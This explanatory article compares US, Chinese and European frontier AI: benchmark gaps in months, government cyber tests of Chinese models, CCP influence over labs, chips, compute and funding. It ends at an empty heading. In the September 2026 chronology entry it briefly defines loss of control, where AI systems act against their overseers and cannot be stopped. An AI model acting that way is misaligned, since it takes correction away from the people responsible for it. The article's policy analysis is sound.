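# The United States, China and Europe in frontier AI, and the case against authoritarian leadership

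## What it means for a country to lead in frontier AI

US companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Chinese companies trail them by some months, and companies in Europe (meaning the European Union) trail by more. Governments care who leads because a system that drafts letters and writes programs can also search software for weaknesses, sort surveillance footage or help steer a drone. A government with authority over the company that builds such a system may get to use it first. Many people in American politics and the AI industry therefore argue that it would be dangerous for an authoritarian state, above all China, to take the lead.

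Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model from the American company Anthropic, can find software vulnerabilities without human help and chain them together. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that if a Chinese laboratory had reached that level first, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which governs China, would have had first access and could have used the model to get further into American infrastructure. The worry in this example is about who holds a new capability during the months when nobody else has it. Anthropic has an interest in the argument, because it competes with Chinese laboratories and would gain from the restrictions on them that it recommends.

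Anyone weighing the argument first needs to know what a country leads in when it "leads in AI", and how a state can lead at all when private companies build the models.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. The frontier advances, so a model can be there in spring and well behind by winter. People usually measure the capability gap between two countries in months, counting from when the leader's models reached the capability of the follower's current best model.

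Compute is the processing power of AI chips. Companies need it both to train a model and to run the finished model for customers. Training adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, using large amounts of data. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient because models have improved for more than a decade as developers used more of it. For the same reason, the American government restricts the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to named countries through laws called export controls.

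Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall a model once it is published, and a user with some skill can remove its safeguards.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely do this with their own models to get a small, cheap model from a large, expensive one. The dispute is over Chinese laboratories that, according to Anthropic, open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models. Distillation is one kind of fast following, which means making progress that costs less because someone else is ahead. A follower also benefits from published ideas, methods already shown to work, and cheaper data.

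### Leading in what?

Leading in AI can mean having the most capable model or the most compute. It can also mean that a country's own firms and offices use AI more than anyone else's, or that the rest of the world relies on its products. Sometimes it means controlling a step in the supply chain that everyone else needs. Europe trails on models, but the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Without them, as Anthropic notes, China's chipmakers cannot produce advanced chips in sufficient quantity or quality.

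Anthropic's own list has four "fronts":

- intelligence: which countries develop the most capable models
- domestic adoption: which countries best work AI into their businesses and public services
- global distribution: whose chips, data centres and models the world economy runs on
- resilience: which countries stay politically stable through the economic upheaval

Anthropic leaves compute off the list because it considers compute an input to every front. It ranks intelligence highest because better models also drive adoption and sales. But it concedes that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply abroad. That is a large concession, since most public argument about who is ahead is only about model scores.

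*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a post in a personal newsletter, gives a longer list of twelve ways to lead, including cyber offence, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing, technical education and the ability to fit AI into institutions. Bauschard offers few measurements of his own, but his argument holds without them. A lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, and a higher place on a general leaderboard does not necessarily do that. For example, an attack tool is worth much less if the other side's defences can stop it.

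Even when "lead" refers only to compute, which country is ahead depends on the ingredient one counts. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which some commentators consider an advantage in AI because data centres use so much power. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, responds that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that power is of little use without advanced chips, where China is far behind. Cheap electricity lets Chinese firms run less efficient chips, but it cannot replace advanced ones.

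Arguments about an authoritarian lead in AI use the word "lead" in different senses. A government that wants to watch its own citizens needs to use AI widely at home, and a model some months old may be good enough. Influence over other countries' rules and habits depends more on whose products those countries buy. Military dominance requires an advantage in capability that the other side cannot counter in time, plus the factories and forces to exploit it. Proving that a country leads in one of these senses therefore does not establish the danger associated with another.

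People also disagree about whether the contest has an end. Anthropic says in its paper that the word "race" is misleading because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. Others expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If that process runs fast enough, a small lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all other states. In that case, having the most capable model would matter more than everything else on these lists. But in the same paper, Anthropic also expects models to help build their successors and describes 2026 as a possible "breakaway opportunity" for American AI.

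### What makes a state authoritarian

An authoritarian state, or autocracy, is one whose rulers cannot lose power in a free election and do not answer to independent courts or a free press. A government can be competent, popular or friendly to the United States and still be authoritarian. Free elections, independent courts and a free press matter here because they are the usual means of undoing a bad decision. Much of the fear about an authoritarian lead is a fear of lock-in, where a political order becomes so stable that it lasts for a very long time or forever.

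The most widely used data on the subject come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), sorts countries into four regime types.

| Regime type | What defines it | Examples, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | Citizens cannot choose the chief executive, or cannot choose the legislature, in multiparty elections | China, Saudi Arabia |
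| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections take place, but freedom of expression and association is too weak for them to be free and fair | Russia, India |
| Electoral democracy | Multiparty elections are free and fair | United States, United Kingdom |
| Liberal democracy | In addition, courts and legislature constrain the executive, and the law protects civil liberties and equal treatment | Germany, France, Netherlands |

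This scheme separates democracies from autocracies by their elections and the freedoms that make those elections meaningful. Courts count only in the higher distinction between liberal and electoral democracies. A country with weak checks on its executive can therefore still count as a democracy. In the 2026 edition, the United States was no longer classified as a liberal democracy, the top category.

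These are expert judgements. Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* explains that more than 4,000 country experts, on average five per topic in each country, answer detailed questions, and that a statistical model then reconciles their answers and estimates how uncertain they are. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. Zambia once went from electoral autocracy to electoral democracy when its score rose from 0.49 to just above the 0.5 threshold. V-Dem marks such borderline cases as a "grey zone", and China is not among them. Disputing where the United States belongs therefore does not cast doubt on China's classification.

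### When private companies build the models

The Chinese state has its own AI laboratories, but the models nearest the frontier come mostly from private companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. "An authoritarian state leads" could therefore mean that the state directs these companies' work, that it mostly leaves them alone but can take over when it chooses, or that it only taxes them and buys their products, as any government might. Which of these is closest to the truth depends on how much control the CCP has over the companies.

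On paper that hold is strong. According to the legal portal China Justice Observer's summary, Chinese intelligence law lets an intelligence agency require any relevant organisation or citizen to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation". American law also lets the government compel companies, for instance to hand over data or to fill defence orders first, but an American company can challenge such an order before an independent judge and a Chinese company cannot. China also regulates AI products directly. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and its rules on generative AI services in August 2023 (Cheng and Lim, 2025, *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*).

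Besides using the law, the Party influences companies through its own channels. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Party wants private companies to serve its goals and quotes Xi Jinping, China's leader, as saying that "the Party is the leader of all". *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (von Carnap, 2025), a memo for the German Council on Foreign Relations, describes the means. Party cells, which are units of CCP members inside a company, give staff ideological instruction, monitor loyalty and in some cases steer executives' decisions. Private companies had 1.6 million of them by 2023, according to official figures, and experts estimate that nearly every technology firm has at least one. A "golden share" is a small stake with outsized rights, which can include a seat on the board, a veto over certain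 decisions or the power to censor content. Companies within the Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance groups have issued them. Regulators also pressure companies by calling them in for formal interviews, of which there were 11,159 in 2024, up from 8,608 in 2022.

Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, is the best-known example of what happens to executives who overstep. He criticised regulators in a speech in 2020, disappeared from public view for three months and spent years out of favour before state media presented him in early 2025 as a loyal entrepreneur. His case was part of a wider campaign against Alibaba, Ant, Meituan and Didi in 2020 and 2021. Johnson argues in *The CCP Absorbs China’s Private Sector*, a Hoover Institution report, that from mid-2021 the Party went further and sought to restore its political authority across the whole economy.

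Cheng and Lim, two law scholars in Hong Kong and Singapore, think this picture is too simple. They read company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents and found that the state is typically a minority investor in AI firms. It has influence through board seats and preferred shares, while private managers, often the founders, run the business. Local governments mostly use subsidies and tax breaks to align firms with national goals, and the firms help shape the rules. The state also restricts what companies may do with government data, which weakens the common claim that Chinese AI firms can freely use state surveillance records.

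Share registers support the same conclusion. *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by WireScreen, which sells ownership data, traced the owners of five leading model start-ups. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, holds 81.6% of its Chinese operating company. A national AI fund holds 0.28%, but under the reported terms of a June 2026 financing round, that is the only outside stake with a vote. Moonshot's direct shareholders all appear to be private, but eighteen government bodies hold 18.1% of its Beijing company through layers of funds. The largest of these holders is the national pension fund.

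Much of this disagreement goes away when everyday management is distinguished from the Party's power to intervene. Cheng and Lim provide good evidence about everyday management, but they acknowledge that public documents cannot capture every channel of state influence, and informal pressure is the kind such documents would miss. Ownership is also weak evidence, as WireScreen acknowledges, and the Chinese authorities did not need a large shareholding to remove Jack Ma from public life. The most defensible reading is that Chinese laboratories compete and set their research agendas largely as businesses do, but that the Party could override them on a matter it considered vital. The CCP could therefore lay claim to a Chinese company's lead, which would give it considerably more than tax revenue even though the lead would not amount to a state project.

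Chinese agencies and the Pentagon can both download an open-weight model without having any authority over the laboratory that made it. The Party's power over a laboratory therefore gives it exclusive access only if the laboratory keeps its best model closed. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving in that direction.

### A short chronology

- July 2017: China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In the English text, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan sets three goals: to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, to lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and to become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. It admits a lag in high-end chips and core algorithms. It also recommends AI for tracking "group cognition and psychological changes" and so maintaining social stability.
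- October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them.
- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost nearly 600 billion dollars of market value in one day. Qian thinks that many Americans still judge China's position by that shock, whatever later measurements show.
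- April 2026: Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. By Anthropic's account, Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025, and a Chinese security analyst compared his own side to people sharpening swords in front of a Gatling gun.
- September 2026: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, above all work against loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and nobody can correct or stop them. Amodei argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects linked to the CCP. Bauschard objected that the essay does not say what the lead consists of. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and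 none of them had a clear answer.

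## How far apart American, Chinese and European models are

Since 2023, every model at the frontier has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects test results on AI models. In its data, which run to December 2025, the lag ranged from four to fourteen months. The best model from the European Union is more than a year behind. Yet newspapers reported in 2026 that China was only weeks behind, or 3%. Much of this disagreement comes from different ways of calculating the gap from test scores.

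### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because the best models soon solve nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. It sets the units of that scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

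CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, builds a similar index and has published its formula. It borrows a method from research on school exams, with models as the students and tasks as the questions:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and a model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the capabilities and difficulties together from the full set of results. Because the estimate accounts for how hard each test was, CAISI can compare models that were not all evaluated on the same tests.

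It takes four more steps to get from an index to a gap in months:

1. Take the models that set a new record when they came out.
2. Fit a straight line to their scores and release dates. In Epoch AI's data since September 2024, the line rises by 14 points a year.
3. Find the date on which the line reached the score of the follower's best model.
4. Count the months since that date.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and scored 157.3. Epoch's line had reached that score around 10 February, so K3 was about five months behind at release. At 14 to 15 points a year, a seven-month gap equals about 8 to 9 points.

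New models raise the frontier in jumps, which the straight line smooths over. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, describes two alternatives. Counting from the frontier model just above the follower's score makes the gap too short, and counting from the one just below makes it too long. On Epoch's scores, DeepSeek-R1, the model that alarmed investors in January 2025, was one month behind OpenAI's higher-scoring o1 and four months behind its lower-scoring o1-mini. The straight line gives a gap of two months.

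The gap also depends on when it is measured. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese score was 153.6, from Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and American models had passed that level more than eight months earlier. When K3 came out, the gap fell to five months. After such a release, the gap grows by a month every month until the next Chinese record, so it looks smallest just when a new Chinese model is in the news. Six days after K3's release, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba.

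### The best model from each region

Epoch's data of 1 September 2026 use the same version of one index for all three regions. The last three columns are calculated from Epoch's trend line.

| Region | Best model | Released | ECI score (90% interval) | US trend reached this score | Lag on release | Lag on 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | – | – | – |
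| China | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | February 2026 | 5 months | 7 months |
| European Union | Mistral Medium 3.5 (Mistral AI) | 28 April 2026 | 142.5 (139.7–145.3) | January 2025 | 15 months | 19 months |

The intervals are wide. K3's alone is consistent with a lag of three to seven months at release. Even so, Europe is clearly behind, because Mistral's best model is roughly level with o1 from December 2024 and five Chinese companies have a better model.

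Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, has published newer scores, but it changes its tests often. In late November its index gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A month earlier, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격* (Park, 2026), an article in a Korean technology newspaper, had put the same Kimi model three points behind the best American one. Between the two reports, Anthropic released a stronger model and Artificial Analysis changed its method, so the scores alone don't show how much of the 15-point increase in the gap is real.

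Changing the tests can change the measured gap between models, even when the models stay the same. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5 at 60 and Kimi K3 at 57. On the September version, reproduced by the newsletter The Code, they scored 50 and 44, which doubled the gap from three points to six. In June, another new version had lowered Fable 5's score from 64.9 to 60 within a week. European scores from one version therefore can't be compared with American and Chinese scores from another. The September announcement named six leading models overall and five leading open-weight models, none of them European.

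### What government testers found

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also ran the downloaded weights itself and gave all models the same supporting software.

On the three mathematics tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro came within a few points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It was much further behind on tests whose questions are not public. It scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, and 46% to 79% on a set of abstract puzzles. Overall, CAISI judged V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. V4 Pro scored 800 points on CAISI's scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving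 a given task are about fourteen times as high.

The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested that it was only two months behind the frontier. In its technical paper, however, DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months, as the American Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) points out.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that its chart shows a widening gap where Artificial Analysis found a steady one. Epoch has no part in CAISI's work, and its scores support CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro is eight months behind, since they put the model at 149.2, just under GPT-5's 150. Epoch's scores do not support a widening gap. Kimi K2.6, the best Chinese model of April, was seven and a half months behind Epoch's line on release, and K3 in July was five. K2.6 also beat V4 Pro, so CAISI's estimate describes one laboratory's model and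 somewhat overstates the lag of China's best.

China did better in CAISI's next test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber skills, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found a similar result for cyber skills. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute used 70 tests of single, narrow skills. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, though the result does not particularly favour his company. The gap was somewhat longer on cyber ranges, which are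 simulated computer networks that a model has to break into over many steps.

The two agencies then tested Kimi K3 together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tasks:

- ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asks it to build the most powerful attack it can from each. K3 scored 32%. The top American models averaged 76%, as Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported.
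- "The Last Ones" is a cyber range that copies a corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average and the top American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and the two best American models in six and seven.

The most serious outcome of exploiting a vulnerability is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker take over the target. On ExploitBench, the best American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average, and K3 achieved it for none. Measuring the gap between models in months does not show this difference. K3 had also topped the coding leaderboard of the ranking site Arena within hours of its launch, a first for a Chinese model, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For the question of which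 government gets a new cyberweapon first, the exploit result deserves more weight than the leaderboard or a general index.

The agencies call these results preliminary. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber capability rests on ExploitBench alone, and the simulated network had no defenders. They also ran the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. With those safeguards on, the models would give less help with an attack, so the gap between what American and Chinese companies offer ordinary users is smaller than the test suggests.

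### How half a year becomes 3%

In October 2026 the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported that the AI gap between the United States and China had narrowed to "around 3 percent", the lowest on record. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) attributes the figure to Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. Its analysts put the gap at 15% early in the year, 9% in May, and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. China Daily does not name the scale they used.

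However, a figure of this kind can be calculated from any index by subtracting the Chinese score from the American score and dividing by the American score. The two models in Epoch's table differ by 5.2 points, which is 3.2% of Claude Fable 5's score. At 14 points a year, the same difference is between four and five months of progress.

Gaps between models are better measured in months than in percentages, because the zero point of a capability index is arbitrary. For the same reason, 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C. GPT-4, from March 2023, has an ECI score of 126, only 22% below that of Claude Fable 5, although more than three years of very fast progress separate the two models. On the scale that Artificial Analysis used in November, a score of 47 is 28% below a score of 65. A percentage gap means little unless the reader knows which index it came from and what a point on that index represents.

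Stanford University's 2026 AI Index has the same problem. Business Today (2026) quotes it as finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. At the end of that month, the best Chinese model in Epoch's data was eight months behind the trend line.

China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, as estimating that China was two to three years behind the United States before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind. His estimate of the current gap is shorter than any of the independent estimates above, but it still leaves the United States in front.

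### What skews the estimates

Epoch dates models by their public release, which favors whichever side releases sooner. A writer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. He adds two months to the American lead to account for this, based on his own estimate. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April, is one clear example of a model missing from Epoch's data. It scored 80% on PortBench in CAISI's tests, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released to the public in late May.

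The gap can also look too small if developers train models on published benchmark questions or close copies of them, which raises scores more than ability. This could explain why DeepSeek does well on public mathematics benchmarks and poorly on private tests, but it could also be that Chinese models really are better at mathematics than at long or unfamiliar work. American companies have the same incentive to train on benchmark questions, so the practice distorts the comparison only if one side does it more. Under either explanation, an index made up mostly of public benchmarks will probably show a smaller gap than private tests do.

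Some of the figures compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. People often confuse the two gaps because China's best models have mostly been open-weight and America's best are closed. But Alibaba keeps the weights of its large Qwen 4 model private, and American companies such as Thinking Machines publish open-weight models. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months, so Epoch presumably matched the models by some method other than the trend line. The four-month figure is therefore not evidence that the seven-month gap between the countries has nearly halved.

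Most of these biases make the American lead look smaller than it is. An Epoch comparison that Tom's Hardware cites put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 in the autumn of 2026. Allowing for unreleased models, a lead of eight or nine months is plausible. A lead of a few weeks or of two years is hard to reconcile with any of the independent tests.

### Who uses the models

Many customers need only a model that is good enough, cheap and easy to adapt. Chinese companies do far better with these customers than their place on the capability indices would suggest.

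The clearest usage figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers access many companies' models. It measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. China Daily reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the 30 days to early October 2026, with about 85 trillion tokens. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third with 55 trillion, and a Tencent model came fourth. The phone maker Xiaomi had two more in the top ten.

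New Chinese entrants can rise quickly. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that Xiaomi went from its first model to nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic within a year. The food-delivery company Meituan reached the top three in June 2026, the month it released its model. Gul counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of Chinese companies that produce competitive models. CAISI had noted this growing depth in November 2025, when it tested an earlier Kimi model.

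Price explains part of the demand for Chinese models. CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on tasks that both could solve. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Open weights are another attraction. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built its own coding model on top of a Chinese open-weight one, according to The Decoder. More companies in Europe and Silicon Valley are now using Chinese models, according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, a Swedish article that draws on the Financial Times.

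OpenRouter is still a poor guide to the whole market. Its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google, as well as those that run downloaded Chinese models on their own servers. The figures also count tokens, not revenue, so a cheap model that handles a lot of routine text can outrank an expensive one that earns far more. Nor do they show how much of the traffic comes from companies in America, Europe or China, or from developing countries, where low prices presumably matter most. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI found that the company's models lagged behind American ones in adoption but were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models.

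Using a Chinese model does not always give China leverage over the user. A company that pays for access to DeepSeek's servers depends on DeepSeek for the price and for continued service, but a company that has downloaded the weights depends on it only for the next version, because nobody can recall them.

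## Chips, money, electricity and researchers in the United States and China

Developing a frontier model takes chips, money, electricity, researchers and data. China has plenty of electricity and capable researchers but too few advanced chips, and that shortage is the biggest constraint on its laboratories. American companies have the chips, but some analysts expect these companies to run short of electricity.

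### Chips

An AI chip has two main parts: logic, which does the calculations, and very fast memory, which supplies the data. Nvidia designs the leading chips in the United States, and TSMC manufactures their logic in Taiwan. According to *Stack battles* (2026), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Nvidia's chips provide up to two-thirds of the world's installed AI computing capacity. Google and Amazon also design their own chips. China's leading designer is Huawei, which sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. Export controls stop Huawei from ordering these chips from TSMC, so it relies on SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer.

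SMIC cannot match TSMC because it has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Lithography uses light to print circuits onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that works on AI risk, explains that only ASML makes EUV machines and that the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer, costs more and makes errors more likely. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects no Chinese EUV machines until after 2030.

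Memory is currently an even tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies wired to the logic through thousands of tiny connections. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to mass-produce it. The United States banned HBM sales to China in December 2024, but by then Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026. SMIC's capacity is less of a problem. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them.

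Epoch compares chip output in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power. The H100 dates from 2022, and Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as powerful. Epoch estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Only 240,000 of Huawei's chips will contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half of Huawei's total will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

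Anthropic cites an estimate that the chips Huawei produces will have 4% of the total processing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures match the high scenario in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis that argues against loosening export controls. In that scenario, Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In the median scenario, it makes half as many, and the percentages are under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic has an interest in showing that the controls work, but it quoted the figures more favourable to Huawei.

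Epoch's more detailed model of memory supply supports the figure for 2026. It also gives just under 4%, and no more than 6% at the extremes of its uncertainty ranges. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate of 1 to 2%. The 2% for 2027 is less certain, because Huawei would probably need foreign or slower memory to reach it. Both percentages compare one American company with one Chinese company, so they leave out chips from Google and Amazon, and from Alibaba, Cambricon and other Chinese designers.

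### How many times more compute the United States has

Estimates of the American advantage in AI computing power range from about 5 times to about 50 times, mostly because analysts count different things. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China and has about 16 times as much. The figure of 16 compares the two countries as a whole, not their AI laboratories, and is close to the ratio of chip ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Chinese companies just over 5%, a ratio of about 14 before adding any other American owners.

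The figure of 11 comes from a study cited by Anthropic, which estimates that America will have access to about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its restrictions on Chinese access to American compute. Tighter restrictions should raise the ratio, so 11 cannot be a later value of the same ratio as 16. The most likely explanation is that the study counts the compute each side can use, including rented chips, while a count of owned chips leaves the rented ones out.

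ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting chips they have bought, made, smuggled or rented abroad. More than a third are rented. The true number could be between 1.8 and 4.8 million, although a second ChinaTalk writer came close to the 2.8 million estimate by working backwards from what Chinese models need. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a count based on customs records, and the legal journal Just Security quotes an estimate by the US Federal Reserve.

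| Measure | United States | China | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in 2026, Nvidia and Huawei only | 23 million H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 26 | Epoch AI |
| Ownership, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | about 14 | Epoch AI |
| Location of AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| Access, including rented and smuggled chips | at most 17 million H100-equivalents | 2.8 million | at most 6 | ChinaTalk |
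| High-end AI compute, October 2025 | 74% | 14% | about 5 | Just Security |

The ratio also depends on American policy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute made in 2026 as China. Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200, a somewhat older chip, would cut this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending mainly on how many China bought.

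These ratios don't apply directly to laboratories, because much of the world's AI compute is used for other work, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. The best laboratory figures are for American companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. With Meta and SpaceXAI, the total is 6.1 million, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. Small Chinese laboratories are much further behind than the national ratios suggest. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

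Researchers quoted by 80,000 Hours would expect China to be about 13 months behind the United States based on compute alone. The average lag since 2023 has been seven months, so Chinese laboratories must be making up for part of the shortfall in compute in other ways, including distillation.

### Money

Investors put $285.9 billion of private money into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to Stanford figures reported by Fortune (2026). This 23-fold difference exaggerates the gap because the figures leave out Chinese state funds and most of what large companies spend on their own data centres. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* puts China's National Venture Capital Guidance Fund at about $138 billion, though the fund also covers semiconductors and quantum computing.

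Capital spending is a better guide to future compute. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and that Goldman Sachs expects them to invest nine times as much by 2027. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the infrastructure company Introl, quotes another Goldman Sachs projection that Chinese internet companies will invest $70 billion in data centres in 2026. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute in the same year, according to Epoch AI.

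American laboratories also earn far more from customers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms make about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that compute accounts for over half of costs at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, and that each spends two to three times what it earns. All three therefore need outside money to keep growing, and American firms can raise much more of it.

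Chinese firms also get less compute for their money. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for them.

Money is still not the main limit for China's largest companies. McGuire thinks they invest so little chiefly because they cannot get the chips to fill more data centres. Time reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company had never had a problem with money, only with bans on advanced chips. Start-ups such as MiniMax and Z.ai, which don't expect to make a profit for the foreseeable future, are probably in a weaker financial position. If Chinese companies could buy as many chips as they liked, lack of revenue might well limit them next.

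### Electricity

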